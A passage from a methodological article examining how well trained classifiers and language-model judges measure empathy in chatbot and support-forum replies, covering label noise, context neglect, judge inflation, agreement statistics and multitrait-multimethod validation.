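Only 115 of the 3,081 Reddit replies contain a weak interpretation. A model that never predicts that level loses less than 4 percentage points of accuracy, so training penalizes it only slightly for failing to learn the level.

Two of the older networks that Sharma and colleagues tested for comparison seem to have answered 0 every time on Reddit explorations. Both had 85.58% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.307, the same results a model would get by always answering 0.

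The EPITOME classifier did better, but probably not by much on the rarest level. If it was about equally good at the other two levels of Reddit interpretations, its macro-F1 of 0.63 implies an F1 of only about 0.15 for the weak level. That would mean it correctly identified three or four of the roughly two dozen weak interpretations in the test set. It was close to a two-level classifier for interpretations. If an intervention moved many replies from no interpretation to a weak one, it could easily miss the change.

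### Noisy labels and unsuitable labellers

Labellers' random mistakes have a limited effect if there are enough examples, because they tend to cancel out. A misunderstanding that labellers share is worse, because the classifier learns it as if it were correct. The held-out labels contain the same misunderstanding, so the classifier scores higher on the test for reproducing it.

In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues used LLMs to try to remove bad labels from the dataset in which people read upsetting news and rated their own feelings. Some of the labels look clearly wrong. One participant wrote "my heart just breaks for the people that are affected" but had an empathy score of 1, the minimum. Another wrote a flat summary of a mining disaster and had a score of 7, the maximum.

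The team had an LLM rate each training essay on the same six feelings that the participants had rated, such as "compassionate" and "tender", and averaged the ratings. If this average differed from the participant's score by more than a set threshold, the team replaced that score with the average. The team then trained RoBERTa on the mixed labels and tested the model on essays with unchanged labels.

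With 1,000 training essays, the median correlation with participants' own scores rose from 0.33 to as much as 0.47. With a larger training set and a threshold of 4 points, it rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Using the LLM's labels for every essay in that larger set lowered the correlation to 0.48. The size of these gains is uncertain because the test set had only 83 essays, but there was some gain with each training set.

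Hasan and colleagues also take the agreement figures as a sign of noise. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 between two different LLMs, but only 0.19 to 0.27 between the LLMs and the participants. Agreement with the participants could also be low because they were reporting what they felt, while the LLMs were rating what the essays expressed. The person who summarised the mining disaster may have clicked carelessly, or may have been deeply moved and written nothing about it. In the second case the label would be true but impossible to learn from the text, so replacing it could still improve the classifier.

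Three of the co-authors compared the two scores for the 20 essays with the largest disagreements, without knowing which score was the LLM's. At least two of them preferred the LLM's score for 18 of the essays. But they were choosing the score that best matched the empathy *expressed* in the essay, which favours the LLM. This method is sensible for building a classifier of expressed empathy, but it can't show that people misreported their feelings.

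Labellers may also be poorly suited to the quality they are labelling. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in the journal Information Systems Research, compared word lists, custom-built models, fine-tuned RoBERTa-style models and LLMs for detecting resilience, empathy and polarity (whether a text is positive or negative). It found that people labelled more accurately when their abilities fitted the task, and that models trained on the labels of poorly matched people performed worse. The theory behind the study is that spotting resilience in a story takes reasoning, while judging polarity depends more on emotional intelligence, and few people excel at both.

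In the same comparison, LLMs matched or beat the trained models without needing a large labelled dataset, and they were more consistent across different kinds of text. There is therefore much less reason to build a new classifier from scratch. However, the comparison tested how well each method classified texts, so it doesn't show which is better at detecting a small change.

### Scoring the reply without the post

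The EPITOME classifier receives the seeker's post, but it makes surprisingly little use of it. When Sharma and colleagues removed the post, accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. (The cost to macro-F1 was larger for Reddit explorations, at 8 points.)

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, tested a classifier that never receives the post. It compares each sentence of a reply with phrases that labellers had highlighted in the training data, and predicts a level from the closest matches. On Reddit it was 88% accurate for emotional reactions, 93% for interpretations and 95% for explorations, all higher than the original classifier. Its macro-F1 was clearly lower for emotional reactions and explorations, and its figures are close to what a model would get if it never predicted the rarest level of each mechanism.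 Still, the post seems almost unnecessary for separating replies that contain empathic wording from those that don't.

The team then tested the original classifier on text where context should matter. They took 1,000 casual chats and 1,000 technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, and inserted a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "What happened?" into a reply in each. The classifier found emotional reactions in 997 of the chats and 992 of the support conversations. It found explorations in 969 of the chats and 994 of the support conversations.

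A human rater might also give some of these replies a 1, since "I'm sorry" suggests some concern in almost any context. But "Why do you feel like that?" isn't an attempt to understand someone who is describing a software problem, and a classifier that used the context properly should have rejected many more of these replies.

Classifiers probably neglect the post because of their training data. On a support forum, nearly every post expresses unhappiness and nearly every "I'm so sorry" is appropriate, so a model can learn to predict the labels from the reply alone. This fails when the reply doesn't fit the post. If the student had written "I passed my nursing exam!", Ana's "Oh no, I feel so sad for you" would be inappropriate, but a classifier that relies on wording would still give it a 2.

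Long replies cause a cruder version of the same problem. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 380 English words, and researchers usually cut off the rest. Hasan and colleagues used this limit for their essays, which are typically only a few sentences long. Chatbot replies can easily be longer, and they often end with a question. If that question is cut off, the classifier will score the reply 0 for explorations.

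### From forum posts to chatbot replies

Researchers also use these classifiers to grade machine-generated text. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed 21 chatbots and found that the developers of two had used empathy classifiers. They point out that a program with only two replies, "I'm happy to hear that" and "I'm sorry to hear that", would look empathic to anyone who rated one exchange at a time. The EPITOME classifier also scores one exchange at a time, and it rewards phrases like these.

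*RE-LLM* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used the EPITOME classifier to evaluate a model that responds to recorded speech, along with several rival models. Average scores for emotional reactions ranged from about 1.6 to 1.9 out of 2. Among the human replies that Sharma and colleagues labelled, the average was 0.5, and only 6% got a 2.

All nine sample replies that Chen and colleagues print get a 2 for emotional reactions, including some that misunderstand the speaker, so the scores may exaggerate how much warmer the chatbots are. In one recording, a person says that "the spring is particularly dense" and rough "for us", apparently describing a busy season. One model replies that it is sorry to hear about the "dense spring" and that it's tough when the weather doesn't cooperate. The same model asks another sad speaker for more context so that it can "offer more specific advice", and this reply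 gets a 2 for explorations although it is asking for information.

Scores this high also leave little room for improvement. If a chatbot averages 1.85, at least 85% of its replies already have the top score, and extra warmth can raise the average by at most 0.15. The classifier could still detect a chatbot becoming colder. More generally, Lahnala and colleagues found a lack of evidence that existing empathy classifiers work well on new kinds of text.

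### When a less accurate classifier ranks better

A classifier that makes many mistakes can still rank chatbots correctly. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) tested this in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, using counterspeech (replies that push back against hate speech). They trained classifiers to detect features including empathy for the targeted group and accusations of hypocrisy. On 100 held-out replies, the empathy classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.81, the same as the average human labeller. The hypocrisy classifier scored only 0.64.

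Zheng and colleagues then had six LLMs write counterspeech with and without each feature. The classifiers ranked the LLMs by how well they had followed these instructions, and two experts did the same using a sample of 100 replies per LLM. The researchers compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The hypocrisy classifier scored 0.87, so it agreed with the experts on 14 of the 15 pairs of LLMs. The empathy classifier's tau was positive but not statistically significant.

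A classifier with higher overall accuracy can still rank two chatbots in the wrong order if it makes more errors on one chatbot's replies. Suppose 70% of chatbot A's replies are empathic and 60% of chatbot B's are. A mediocre classifier that correctly labels 75% of empathic replies and 75% of unempathic ones, whichever chatbot wrote them, will score A at 60% and B at 55%. Both scores are too low, but A still ranks first. A better classifier might correctly label 90% of both kinds of reply, except that B's unempathic replies are full of stock sympathy and it correctly labels only 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but it will score A at 66% and B at 70%, which wrongly ranks B first.

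Zheng and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing models should test a classifier on ranking as well as accuracy. That seems right, but six LLMs are too few to show that the empathy classifier ranks badly. After it failed, the team switched to one that had passed the same test and was trained on a single labeller's judgments. But with five such classifiers to try and only six LLMs to rank, one might pass partly by luck.

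### Why held-out accuracy says little about small changes

Held-out examples come from the same forums and labellers as the training data, so accuracy on them shows how a classifier performs on similar text. Much of that performance comes from distinguishing replies that contain some warmth, or a question, from replies that contain none. Detecting whether a retrained chatbot's replies became slightly more empathic is a different task on different text.

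A classifier that assigns every EPITOME level correctly can still miss a real increase in warmth, because the increase can leave the correct level unchanged, as it did when Ana was retrained. It could label thousands of such before-and-after pairs and still show no change.

The same doubt applies to the original study's conclusion that most supporters don't learn empathy with practice. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifier on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges and found that supporters' emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years, while interpretations and explorations stayed almost constant. The fall shows that the classifier's scores for emotional reactions could change. For the other two mechanisms, supporters may not have improved, or they may have improved in ways that three coarse levels don't capture. Readers can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

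A poor classifier, however, may detect a small change if its error rates stay constant. Suppose retraining raises the share of a chatbot's replies that explore the user's feelings from 50% to 55%, and the classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75. The measured rise will be 2.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher needs about 6,300 replies from each version of the chatbot, versus about 1,600 with a perfect classifier. Scoring that many replies is expensive with human raters but easy with software.

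However, the classifier's error rates may change when the chatbot is retrained. If retraining only made the chatbot ask questions like "Do you want to talk?" more often, the classifier's specificity might fall from 0.75 to 0.70 on the new replies. Measured exploration would then rise by the same 2.5 points with no real change in exploration. The classifier's accuracy on the held-out forum posts would be the same whether or not the rise was real.

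## How language-model judges score empathy and how well they match people

A trained classifier's definition of empathy comes from labelled examples, so changing it requires new labels and retraining. An LLM judge's definition comes largely from its prompt. A researcher can switch from EPITOME to Lend an Ear by changing the questions in the prompt, and can change the model by editing a line of code. Two studies that both report "empathy as rated by GPT-4o" may therefore have used quite different instruments.

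### What makes up a judge

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) built a fairly typical judge to score therapists in about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts. Their prompt told the model to act as a professional evaluator of empathy, defined EPITOME's three mechanisms and their levels, and gave the client's words and the therapist's response. The model had to explain its rating in at most 70 words, citing phrases from the response, and then score each mechanism 0, 1 or 2. For Ben's reply to the student, it might quote "It must be lonely" and then give scores of 0, 2 and 2. The team ran the judge three times on every utterance and averaged the ratings.

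Each of these choices, including the choice of model, can change the scores. When Chen and colleagues used the same prompt with different models to rate clients' anxiety, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human raters at an ICC of 0.47 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.75. A company can also change a model without renaming it, so the team recorded exact version numbers and dates of access.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well judges match people. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test on 859 online therapy sessions. When researchers replaced minimal instructions with detailed scoring guidelines, the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose by about 24%. GPT-4's correlation rose by 76% on a subtle item, whether the counsellor and client liked each other. The best combination of model and prompt still reached only about 0.50 overall, though all the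 models were old.

Researchers disagree about how many levels a rating scale should have. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three because people find it hard to tell a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may explain why an earlier mental-health study found very little agreement between judges and people. Fewer levels make agreement easier but hide small differences.

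Some prompts include examples that people have already scored. The order of the output can also matter, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. Chen and colleagues asked for the explanation before the score, so the explanation could influence the score. Yao and colleagues asked for the score first and a one-sentence reason afterwards, so the written reason can't have influenced the score.

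*Temperature* controls how much chance goes into choosing each token. If the model gives a possible score a raw value *z*, then at temperature *T*:

probability of that score ∝ exp(*z* / *T*)

Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge gives Ana's reply a score of 1 with probability 0.55 and a score of 2 with probability 0.45. Over many runs, her score will average 1.45. At temperature zero, the judge always gives the more likely score, so she gets a 1 every time. If Ana then makes the reply slightly warmer and the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, her average at temperature 1 rises to 1.52, but her score at temperature zero jumps from 1 to 2. A researcher who uses temperature zero gets steadier scores but can't see when two scores were almost equally likely.

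Finally, a program has to extract the score from the judge's answer. Yao and colleagues used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. If a judge writes "2 or 3", a pattern that takes the first digit will record a 2. Discarding such answers instead would exclude the replies that were hardest for the judge to score.

An agreement figure measures how well a particular combination of model, prompt, scale and settings matches people's scores on a particular kind of text. Changing the model, prompt, scale or settings creates a new instrument, so the earlier figure may no longer apply.

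### Experts, crowdworkers and an LLM on 200 conversations

The most detailed comparison of how judges and people score empathy is Kumar and colleagues' 2026 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence. Their 2025 preprint gives the individual kappas. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own scoring scheme. The schemes are EPITOME, Perceived Empathy, Lend an Ear, and the older Empathetic Dialogues, and together they contain 21 questions, or sub-components.

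Three communication experts independently answered every question, producing 3,150 ratings. All three are co-authors of the paper, and one had trained with another. Three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the same conversations at temperature zero. Their prompt explained the scheme and included three examples with the experts' scores. The LLMs gave fairly similar ratings, so the main results use only Gemini 2.5 Pro. For three of the schemes, the crowdworkers' ratings came from the original datasets.

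The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the LLM and the experts. *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026) summarizes this result as AI models judging empathy in text "almost as well as human experts".

The LLM was almost as reliable as an expert, although its weighted kappa of 0.60 is higher than the experts' 0.58. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but they compared the LLM with the median of all three, which is less noisy than any single expert's rating. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and each expert has a reliability of 0.58, the average of three experts has a reliability of 3 × 0.58 / (1 + 2 × 0.58), or 0.81. A fourth, equally reliable expert would then agree with that average at √(0.58 × 0.81), or about 0.68, which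 is somewhat higher than the LLM's 0.60.

The medians also conceal large differences between questions:

| Question | Experts with each other (median) | LLM with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
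| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The LLM tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions). Both kinds of agreement were high for asking questions and giving advice.

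On interpretations, two of the three experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.62) much more than with the third (0.26 and 0.29), so the third was reading the question differently. The median expert rating mostly follows the two who agreed, and so did the LLM, which is why the LLM seems to agree with the experts better than they agree among themselves.

The LLM did worst on dismissing emotions, with a kappa of 0.17, compared with a moderate 0.49 for the experts. In one conversation a supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. The low kappa may rest on very few conversations if most supporters weren't dismissive. A judge meant to catch cold or belittling replies still needs testing on such replies, because a good overall figure doesn't show how well it detects them.

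The LLM also fell well short of the experts on the single Empathetic Dialogues question about empathy, which asks whether the responses showed an understanding of the person's feelings. A researcher writing a quick prompt might use a similar question.

These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 conversations per question. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.75, and the kappas are probably about as uncertain. The difference between 0.59 and 0.64 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.17 and 0.86 is clearly too large for that.

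### How well the crowdworkers did

The preprint reports the median agreement between crowdworkers and experts as 0.33 in the results and 0.20 in the discussion. The 0.33 figure is correct, because it matches the median of the 21 individual kappas.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In the EPITOME conversations, crowdworkers found strong interpretations half the time, while the experts found them 20% of the time. When a supporter asked "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", the crowdworker scored the question as a strong exploration. The experts called it weak because it puts the work of support back on the person asking for help.

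Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from freelancers, the EPITOME crowdworkers. These workers matched the experts well on emotional reactions (0.70), less well on explorations (0.51) and poorly on interpretations (0.37). A classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would match the experts no better than they did.

The LLM's advantage over the crowdworkers comes partly from having seen three examples scored by the experts. Kumar and colleagues argue that training crowdworkers wouldn't close the gap, because the EPITOME freelancers had up to an hour of training and still fell short on explorations. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close it either.

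### The case against F1

Researchers often treat experts' median rating as the correct answer and report the judge's F1 score, as they would for a classifier. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is misleading in several ways when the quality being scored is subjective.

F1 depends on the number of levels in the rating scale. The experts' average F1 was 64 on EPITOME, which has three levels, and 32 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. But they agreed slightly better on Perceived Empathy, as measured by weighted kappa. F1 was lower there because it counts a 5 against a 6 as a complete miss, and near misses are common with seven levels.

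Some researchers avoid this by splitting the scale in two, for example by counting any score of 4 or more as empathic. The result then depends on the cut-off. For one Perceived Empathy question, about whether the discloser would feel accepted, the F1 between an expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 95 across cut-offs. With a suitable cut-off, every Perceived Empathy question had an F1 of 100, although most kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6.

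One very common label can produce a high F1, just as it can produce high percent agreement. Kappa can also mislead when labels are rare, so the argument for it is weaker than the accompanying recommendation to report how well experts agree with each other on the same question and compare the judge with that. By that standard, a kappa of 0.59 is good for interpretations but disappointing for explorations.

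### Experts, crowdworkers or recipients

Experts may not be the best standard for judging empathy. The psychologists who collected the Perceived Empathy conversations also asked the people who shared their troubles how the replies made them feel, so Kumar and colleagues could compare the raters with these recipients on six of the nine questions. Crowdworkers agreed with the recipients with a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for experts.

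The untrained crowdworkers may have understood the recipients better than the professors did. But Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would also make their ratings similar. Weighted kappa can't rule this out, because it counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement. For example, if the recipients rate five replies 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 and an expert rates them 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, they rank the replies identically, but their weighted kappa is 0.11.

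So the figure shows that an expert's score is a poor estimate of the score a recipient would give, though experts may still be able to tell which replies helped more. A judge that matches experts probably estimates recipients' scores poorly too. On the six questions about how the discloser would feel, the LLM's kappa ranged from 0.45 to 0.63 with the experts and from 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowd.

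Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem when their judge rated rapport, the bond between therapist and client, from transcripts, as an outside observer would. They point out that observers' and clients' views of the relationship are only weakly related, and that clients' views better predict the results of therapy.

The claim being tested determines whose ratings to check the judge against. Experts are a sensible choice for testing whether a chatbot uses the listening techniques that communication courses teach. Testing whether people feel cared for requires asking them, at least about a sample of replies large enough to check the judge against. Crowdworkers are useful for predicting how a reply will strike an ordinary reader, which may be what matters for a public-facing product.

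### Judges that overrate chatbots

People wrote the supporters' messages in all 200 conversations in Kumar and colleagues' study. Companies mostly want to score chatbots, and the evidence on how well judges do that is less reassuring.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on a much larger collection, MentalAlign-70k. It has 1,000 one-turn conversations about mental health, each with one human reply and nine replies from different LLMs. Three people with psychiatric training and four LLMs (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each rated all 10,000 replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. To avoid bias, the team left out each judge's ratings of replies from its own model family.

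The team averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before calculating the ICCs. The table gives the range across the four judges. Its second column gives the difference in average human rating between the highest-rated and lowest-rated models.

| Attribute | Gap between models | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement | Judge's average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.52 | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
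| Guidance | 1.44 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 1.44 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.98 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Understanding | 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

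The language-model judges ranked the nine models on empathy in roughly the same order as people did, but gave them much higher scores. GPT-4o's scores averaged 4.78 out of 5, while people's averaged 3.96. GPT-4o might therefore work well for ranking chatbots, but a company that advertised its average score would overstate how empathetic people found them.

Even the ranking is uncertain, because nine models are a small sample. The 95% interval for Claude's consistency on empathy ran from 0.43 to 0.96.

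A good ICC on averages is also weak evidence that judges score single replies accurately. The judges' mean squared error on empathy was between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the average bias leaves a typical disagreement of about 0.9 points per reply, nearly as large as the gap between the most and least empathic models. Most of that disagreement cancels out in an average over 1,000 replies, but not when a company flags individual replies for low empathy.

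Badawi and colleagues suggest that judges do badly on safety and relevance because they lack specialist knowledge. The narrow range of human scores in the table could also explain the safety result. People gave every model an average of at least 4.46 for safety, and such a narrow range lowers the ICC even if the judge's errors are no larger than on guidance. Distinguishing between these explanations would require including some clearly unsafe replies in the study.

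Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, found the same generosity in LLM judges when comparing them with a stronger human panel. They had 100 mental health professionals rate answers to 100 questions from a counselling forum. Each question had answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus the most upvoted answer from a human therapist, and five professionals rated each answer without knowing who had written it. Nine LLMs then rated the answers under the same rubric. The LLM judges systematically overrated the models' answers and missed safety problems that the professionals had flagged. The most common of these problems was medical advice that only a clinician should give.

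Missing unsafe advice, unlike overrating every answer equally, can change a ranking, since some models gave such advice twice as often as others.

The professionals in CounselBench agreed unusually well about empathy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. Each saw all four answers to a question together, and the answers were very different, with Llama 3.3's averaging 4.22 for empathy and the therapists' only 2.72. Agreement would probably have been lower if the professionals had rated answers from four versions of the same chatbot.

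### When two judges disagree

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches in which a doctor gives a patient a diagnosis. The researchers varied the illness and the patient's age, sex, education and region of origin to make 156 cases. Both models then rated both sets of speeches for affective and cognitive empathy.

The two judges, GPT-4o and Claude, gave ratings that correlated at less than 0.5, and they rarely agreed on which cases had the most empathic speeches. The choice of judge also changed the findings. GPT-4o rated speeches to children and older patients as warmer than those to middle-aged patients, but in Claude's ratings that difference wasn't statistically significant.

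GPT-4o and Claude both scored GPT-4o's speeches higher than Claude's on affective empathy. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o's speeches were warmer, but the research team concludes that GPT-4o inflates its own scores and Claude deflates its own. GPT-4o did rate its speeches higher than four members of the team did, but those four never rated Claude's. GPT-4o may score all speeches generously, which would fit its affective empathy scores being about 0.3 points higher than Claude's regardless of who wrote the speech.

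Yao and colleagues also describe cognitive empathy as stable across patients, because its averages stayed between 2.8 and 3.0. The scale stops at 3, so almost every speech had the top score. Cognitive empathy could have varied without the judges being able to record it.

Judges sometimes agree more closely than this. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three LLMs from different companies graded 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Each pair of judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92, which means they agreed on the order of at least 96% of the pairs of models. The judges applied criteria that physicians had written for each conversation, which left much less to interpretation than an instruction like "rate the empathy from 1 to 3". The scores were also averaged over hundreds of conversations, and some of the models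 were far apart, both of which make similar rankings more likely. The agreement is good evidence that the choice of judge made little difference there, but it isn't evidence that physicians would have produced the same ranking, because judges can share a mistake.

### Warmth and understanding in therapy transcripts

Chen and colleagues compared their judge with three human raters on 50 therapist utterances for each part of empathy. The raters were students who had taken psychology courses and trained on the scoring scheme, and the team warns against reading the results as agreement with clinicians.

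The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had an ICC with the students of 0.75 for interpretations, 0.73 for explorations and 0.60 for emotional reactions. Emotional reactions also had the lowest agreement among the students themselves, whereas the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed least on the interpretations part of EPITOME.

The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues report the reliability of an average over raters, which is higher than that of one rater. For three raters, the conversion is:

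reliability of one = reliability of average / (3 − 2 × reliability of average)

The students' figures of 0.63 for emotional reactions, 0.76 for interpretations and 0.83 for explorations become about 0.37, 0.52 and 0.61. In the other study, the experts' median kappas for the same categories were 0.53, 0.29 and 0.76. Explorations rank highest in both studies, but interpretations rank second for the students and last for the experts.

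The different material may explain the reversal. Therapists spend much of a session putting a client's feelings into words, so a sample of what they say probably includes many clear interpretations. They are often more restrained about their own feelings than people on Reddit, so raters would have to guess whether a neutral sentence is warm. Training may also matter, since the students practised and discussed the definitions while the experts received only a brief overview. With 50 items in each study, some of the reversal could also be due to chance. Judges that score one facet of empathy better than another in one study may not do so on other text, so anyone relying on that difference would need to check it on the text they plan to score.

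### Whether stronger models judge better

Most of the judges in these studies are old. Kumar, Badawi, Yao and their colleagues tested only models from 2024 or the first half of 2025. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether newer models do better by giving five of them the prompts the team had developed with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows each model's ICC with the human raters.

| Model | Empathy (average of three mechanisms) | Rapport |
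|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.81 |

All the newer models beat GPT-4o-mini on empathy. Among these, price and general ability did little to predict scores. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is larger and more expensive than Sonnet 4.6 but came last of all six models on rapport.

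Chen and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and got similar results, which shows that prompts written for one model can work on others. They take the results as evidence that accuracy depends on the prompts rather than on any one company's model, but their comparison can't show that because the prompts didn't vary.

Research on a different kind of judgment gives more reason for caution. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. As with empathy, the only standard is the opinions of people who often disagree. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored again. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores and strong confidence.

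Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best at general agentic tasks. The team thinks future models could match the researchers' level of agreement.

With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models, but it does show that none of them came close to the researchers. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A stronger model can have this kind of validity problem just as easily as a weaker one.

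Recognising warmth in a reply is probably easier than recognising a good research idea, and the judges' results on empathy are much better. But TASTE makes it hard to argue that a new model must be a good judge because it is good at other tasks. Kumar and colleagues measured their 0.60 on a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, with their own prompt and examples. A researcher who uses that prompt with a newer model has to measure the agreement again. This takes little work because most of the study's data is public, though the newer model may have been trained on the conversations and their ratings. A few dozen freshly rated replies from the chatbot that the researcher wants to score would be a better test.

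## When judges and classifiers score the same text

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 replies for warmth with both a trained classifier and an LLM judge, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.60. The researcher can't tell from this correlation alone whether both instruments are measuring warmth, how pleasant a reply seems overall, or how long it is.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that every score reflects both the quality being measured (the trait) and the procedure used to measure it (the method). To separate the two, they proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and correlating every set of scores with every other.

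This invented example has two facets of empathy and two instruments. The correlations in bold are between different instruments' scores for the same facet.

| | Classifier, warmth | Classifier, understanding | Judge, warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, understanding | 0.25 | | |
| Judge, warmth | **0.60** | 0.30 | |
| Judge, understanding | 0.45 | **0.50** | 0.80 |

The bold figures are clearly above zero, so they meet Campbell and Fiske's first requirement, convergent validity. They should also be higher than the correlations between different facets scored by different instruments (0.30 and 0.45 here), and they are, though only narrowly for understanding.

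Finally, scores for one facet should agree across instruments more than different facets agree within one instrument. The classifier passes, because its warmth and understanding scores correlate at only 0.25. The judge fails, because its warmth scores match its own understanding scores (0.80) much better than they match the classifier's warmth scores (0.60). (Campbell and Fiske also want the facets to show the same pattern of correlations throughout the matrix, but that takes at least three facets.)

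Psychologists call the judge's problem a *halo effect*, in which one overall impression influences every rating. Some correlation between the facets is normal, since warm replies may really be more understanding. But unless noise has lowered the correlations across instruments, they suggest that the true correlation is much weaker than 0.80. A researcher using this judge couldn't claim that retraining had improved a chatbot's understanding but not its warmth.

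People produce halo effects too, as the experts seem to have done with the nine Perceived Empathy questions. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their peers' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, argues that for feedback and monitoring progress, halo and severity matter more than whether judges rank essays in the same order.

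### Four causes of disagreement

When two instruments disagree, the pattern of disagreement can help to show why.

A judge and a classifier may define empathy differently. Cleo's "I failed mine twice" counts in her favour under EPITOME but could count against her under Lend an Ear. Such disagreements occur mostly in a recognisable kind of reply, and averaging many runs doesn't remove them. Rewriting the judge's prompt to match the definitions used for the classifier's labels should reduce them.

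If noise causes the disagreement, the judge's scores for the same reply will vary between runs by about as much as they differ from the classifier's, and averaging the runs will bring the judge's score closer to the classifier's. A classifier gives identical text the same score every time, so the researcher has to test it for noise with trivial edits, such as changing "I'm" to "I am".

Instruments also differ in *resolution*, the smallest difference they can register. When Ana's reply became warmer, its EPITOME score stayed at 2, but a judge's score on a seven-point scale might have risen from 5 to 6. The coarser instrument gives many ties where the finer one gives different scores, but the two rarely rank a pair of replies in opposite orders.

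The remaining cause of disagreement is that something irrelevant, such as a reply's length, affects one instrument's scores. To test for this, the researcher puts both instruments' scores on the same scale, subtracts one from the other for each reply, and checks whether the difference rises with length. If it does, the instruments should agree better on replies of similar length.

### Six judges and six safety criteria

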